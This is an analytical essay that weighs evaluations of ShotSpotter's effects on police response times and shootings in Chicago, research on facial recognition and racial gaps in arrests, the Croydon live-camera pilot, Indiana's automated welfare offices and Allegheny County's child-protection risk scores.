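Arrival times are missing for 45% of the calls because officers didn't report reaching the scene. The missing share rose by about 4 percentage points after police adopted ShotSpotter, though this increase was only borderline significant. Topper and Ferrazares suggest that hurried officers skip the report. If so, the missing arrivals are probably the slow ones, and the true delay is longer than 103 seconds. But officers might also skip the report when they arrive quickly and walk into a fight.

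Dispatch times have no such gaps, and the delay in dispatch was about the same whether or not the officer later reported arriving, so the 22% figure for dispatch is more reliable than the 13% figure for arrival.

The estimates passed several other tests. Response times showed no obvious trend in the year before the sensors arrived. The results held when Topper and Ferrazares left out each district in turn, the pandemic year of 2020, or calls from people who had heard shots. A method that avoids using earlier adopters as a comparison group gave slightly larger delays of 72 and 121 seconds.

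In one check, they dropped the ten districts that never had ShotSpotter, and the estimates were still positive but no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to losing nearly half the data, which is plausible. But it also means the result relies on comparing Chicago's most violent districts with calmer ones, and response times in the two groups might have diverged even without ShotSpotter.

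### Gun violence, gun recoveries and lives

Slower responses to other calls might be worth accepting if the sensors reduced shootings. In *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024) compared districts that had the sensors with weighted combinations of districts that did not. Across 11 phases of expansion from 2012 to 2018, they found no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or gun crime in general. Police did recover more guns, but that is a change in police activity that could happen without any change in how often people fire guns.

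Studies of other cities mostly agree, according to the review by Connealy and colleagues. In Kansas City, residents' calls about gunfire fell by 22% relative to similar streets, but shootings and gun robberies did not change. Calls can fall without a fall in gunfire, because people may stop calling 911 once they expect the sensors to report it. However, two studies found that violent gun crime fell, by about 24% in Winston-Salem and 46% in Cincinnati.

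In Detroit, Davis and colleagues compared neighbourhoods that got ShotSpotter in March 2021 with others that got it in October 2022. Relative to the later adopters, violent crime fell by 6.5% and non-violent crime rose by 8.5%. They conclude that the technology reduces violent crime, but neither result was significant at the usual 5% level, and there is no more reason to believe the fall in violent crime than the rise in non-violent crime.

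Gunshot-related calls for service in Detroit more than quadrupled, but police travel times did not change significantly. This may be consistent with the Chicago findings, because travel time normally starts when an officer sets off, and more than half of Chicago's delay came earlier, while callers waited for a dispatcher to find an available officer.

The sensors might also save people who have already been shot, by bringing officers with tourniquets sooner. *Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing*, a working paper released in November 2026, uses data on more than 41,000 shooting victims in Chicago to compare those on either side of the borders between districts with and without ShotSpotter. Its estimate, reported by Hecke (2026) in *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago*, is about 49 fewer deaths a year. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers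 calculate that conventional tests would need about 87 years of Chicago data to settle the question. Connealy and colleagues' finding of no effect on fatal shootings is therefore weak evidence against a benefit of this size.

The researchers argue that a city has to decide without waiting 87 years. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the US government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so preventing one death a year would cover the contract. They estimate a 70% to 99.6% chance that the benefits exceeded the costs, where the higher figure assumes that the sensors did not cause more shootings. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain estimate, but a full account would also include officers' time and what happened to other callers who waited longer.

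### The dispute over Chicago's shutdown

Mayor Brandon Johnson ended the ShotSpotter contract, and the sensors stopped sending alerts to police in September 2024. This let researchers measure the effect again. If ShotSpotter had slowed responses to other emergencies, those responses should have become faster after it was removed.

UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that police responded faster to urgent calls not about gunshots after the city shut down ShotSpotter. In beats (police patrol areas) that had ShotSpotter's gunshot sensors, response times to these calls were 4.2 minutes shorter in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before. Mayor Brandon Johnson cited the analysis as proof that the decision to end the system's use was right. Robert Vargas, the sociologist who leads the project, told WTTW News in *CPD Officers Responded Faster to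 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) that ShotSpotter had clearly wasted officers' time.

SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, objected in the company's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis compared a spring and summer with an autumn and winter, when police have fewer emergencies to answer. Response times had also improved in beats that never had the sensors. These objections can be checked against the project's own figures, though SoundThinking has an interest in the dispute because Chicago is looking for a new gunshot detection system. In November 2026, the city council gave officials 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, as Lum (2026) reports in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.

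| Improvement in response time, in minutes | Former ShotSpotter beats | Other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.22 | 2.04 | 2.18 |
| January–September 2024 and 2025 | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

Both objections are right about the headline figure. Subtracting the improvement in other beats cuts that figure by almost half, and comparing the same months of the year reduces it to about a minute and a quarter.

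Clark also claims that a year-on-year comparison would have shown almost no effect. Clark's evidence is a list of monthly gaps between the two sets of beats from March 2024 to February 2025, in which the ShotSpotter beats were mostly slower in spring and early summer and faster in winter. But the list covers only one summer and one winter, with the shutdown between them, so it can't be used to tell whether the season or the shutdown caused the change. The project's year-on-year figures leave a difference of 1.26 minutes, which is not close to zero.

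The shutdown may still not have caused that difference. In The College Fix's *UChicago study on faults of gunshot detection tool faces criticism* (2026), VerBruggen points out that responses at the start averaged more than 15 minutes in the ShotSpotter beats and around 10 minutes elsewhere, so the ShotSpotter beats had more room to improve. Response times elsewhere fell by 1.10 minutes, or 11% of 10 minutes. An 11% fall from 15 minutes would be 1.65 minutes, which leaves only 0.7 minutes that the shutdown could account for. Crime was also falling across the country, which could have freed more officers in the most violent areas. The project published no standard errors, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference might be chance.

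The analysis leaves out calls about gunshots, which the sensors were supposed to help with. Vargas told WTTW News that police data did not always distinguish ShotSpotter alerts from 911 calls. Leaving out gunshot calls is reasonable for measuring the harm to other callers, but the result doesn't show whether gunshot victims now wait longer.

Vargas later acknowledged in a letter to a council committee that the study was not meant to "establish definitive causation" and promised a causal analysis, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). Clark also complained that the project had published no methodology. The project's website now offers data and code for replicating the study (UChicago Justice Project, *After ShotSpotter*).

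SoundThinking's preferred evidence has a similar weakness. The company cites police figures showing that from 2019 to 2024 officers responded about 2.4 minutes faster to gun violence when only ShotSpotter reported it than when only a 911 caller did. But officers often fail to record their arrival, and a researcher told South Side Weekly that nobody knows whether this happens equally often for both kinds of report. The figures also compare different incidents, all from when the system was in use. To measure how deployment changed response times, a researcher would need to know how quickly police reached similar shootings without the sensors, including shootings that nobody reported.

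Evidence from both the introduction and the removal of ShotSpotter suggests that it slowed police responses to other urgent calls. Response times rose by about 1.7 minutes when the sensors were introduced and fell by perhaps 0.7 to 1.3 minutes when they were removed. The shutdown figures are too rough to confirm the earlier study on their own, but a large slowdown after the shutdown would have been a reason to doubt that study.

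### Facial recognition and racial gaps in arrests

The ShotSpotter studies use data on which districts had the sensors, when the sensors began operating and how many alerts police received. Research on facial recognition usually has much less data. Two studies led by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson appear to reach opposite conclusions about the technology's effect on arrests.

Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, compared arrest rates across 1,136 American cities in 2016. Cities whose police used facial recognition had higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people than similar cities without it, so the racial gap was wider. The pattern was mainly in arrests of adults.

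The study used a doubly robust method, which combines two models. The first estimates how likely each city was to have the technology given its recorded characteristics. The method uses it to give more weight to cities that are unusual for their group, such as a non-adopter that looks like a typical adopter. The second predicts arrests from the same characteristics. The estimate is right if either model is right, but only if the records include everything that affects both adoption and arrests. A police force that was already arresting more Black people might also have been keener to buy surveillance technology, and a single year of data can't show which came first.

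*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) applied difference-in-differences to data from 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It found that facial recognition reduced felony violence and homicide without widening racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

Both results could accurately describe their data. If the cities that adopted the software had a wider racial gap in arrests than other cities, by the same amount before and after adoption, a single-year comparison would show that difference, while difference-in-differences would find no effect.

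The studies also counted different arrests. Police often use face matching to identify someone recorded by a shop's camera or suspected of fraud. If the software widened the gap in arrests for theft, a study of violent offences would not detect it.

The later design is better suited to finding an effect. Cities that adopted early saw larger falls in violence, which the study interprets as a sign that the benefits grow with time. But growing effects can bias an ordinary fixed-effects regression when cities adopt in different years. A city that buys facial recognition may also hire analysts or install cameras in the same year, which would make the effect of facial recognition hard to isolate.

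Both studies compare cities that had the technology with cities that didn't, but having it is a poor guide to how much police used it. Detroit police had facial recognition in 2025 but ran only nine searches all year. Even if every search had led to an arrest, nine arrests would barely change the arrest figures for a city of more than 600,000 people. British forces ran hundreds of thousands of searches in a year. Counting cities like Detroit as adopters makes the average effect smaller than any effect in places that use the software heavily. If a study finds a large effect among cities that hardly run any searches, something other than the software probably caused it.

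Neither study therefore settles whether face matching widens racial gaps in arrests. A better study would record the number of searches in each city and year, the race of the people police investigated as a result, and arrests for the offences that police use the software to investigate. The much higher false-positive rates for Black women in the British laboratory tests are a reason to look for this effect, but they do not show how large it is.

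### The Croydon cameras

The Metropolitan Police fixed live facial recognition cameras to lampposts and buildings in Croydon, south London, for a pilot from October 2025 to March 2026. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same six months a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces, and police made 173 arrests and recorded one false alert.

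Unlike the first Chicago figure, this one compares the same months of different years, so it accounts for seasonal changes in crime. But the police gave no figure for a comparison area, so the fall may have been part of a wider trend. Police also chose Croydon partly because its crime rate was high, and an area picked after a bad year will often improve without any help.

Police made the arrests in 24 operations, at a rate of one every 35 minutes, which implies that the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months, or little more than 2% of the time. The cameras could have deterred crime the rest of the time if people didn't know when they were on, but crediting them with the whole fall in crime would require evidence from other areas.

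Earlier deployments also make the baseline unclear. Police had already used mobile facial recognition vans in Croydon, so the comparison may be between fixed cameras and vans rather than fixed cameras and no facial recognition. The number of arrests doesn't measure the deployment's effect either. Some of the 173 people were wanted for serious crimes such as kidnap and rape, and police might have found some of them anyway, though perhaps later.

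### Indiana's automated welfare offices

The strongest evidence from public services comes from Indiana's automated welfare system, which was not AI. In 2007, the state began to replace local caseworkers with call centres, online forms and central document processing run by IBM. Officials stopped the expansion after it had reached about two-thirds of the state's counties, which left the rest as a comparison group.

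*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), by the economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer, measured the effects of automation using linked records on nearly 3 million recipients. After one year, enrolment was 15% lower in food assistance, 24% lower in cash assistance and 4% lower in Medicaid than it would otherwise have been. The study needed comparison counties because a recession was pushing more people to seek help.

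Much of the difference between programmes came from recertification, in which recipients prove they still qualify. A family that couldn't get through to the call centre or whose documents went missing could lose benefits without any official deciding that it was ineligible. An audit of the system's eligibility decisions would miss families that gave up before anyone made a decision.

The average falls also don't show who lost out. Existing recipients who dropped out because of automation tended to be needier, while the new applicants it kept out tended to be less needy. These losses have opposite effects on average need, so a study that only compared the average recipient before and after automation could find little change.

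Medicaid enrolment did not fully recover after the state abandoned the system. Some effects of a deployment can therefore outlast it. If a study tries to measure a system's effect by switching it off and the harm persists, enrolment barely changes, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the system had no effect.

### Child-protection calls in Allegheny County

In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began showing risk scores to its child-protection hotline staff. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home, and shows this as a score from 1 to 20. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator, which the county calls "screening in" the call.

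In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office* (2019), Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince compared trends before and after the county adopted the tool. They found a moderate improvement in the accuracy of decisions to investigate and a small decline in the accuracy of decisions not to investigate. The share of calls screened in had been falling before the tool was adopted and then stopped falling. They found no large or consistent differences by race.

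The data came from one county with no comparison group, so anything else that changed in 2016 could explain the results. Accuracy was also hard to measure independently, because the measure depended partly on what caseworkers did next. If a high score made a caseworker more likely to open a case, the decision to investigate would look more accurate even if the score had identified no extra children at risk.

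A later study by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), examined four years of decisions made with the tool. If workers had followed the algorithm alone, the county's investigation rates for calls about Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. Their actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for information unavailable to the algorithm.

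As with the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the 11-point reduction measures the effect of overrides rather than the effect of deployment, which depends on how wide the gap was before the county had a score. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, because the study did not establish how many calls in each group concerned a child in danger.

A fault in the tool gave better evidence that the workers used their own judgement. For a time, the tool showed some workers the wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though they could not see the correct score and some overrides required a supervisor's approval. A test of the software alone would have counted every wrong score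 as an error, including those that workers caught before they affected a family.
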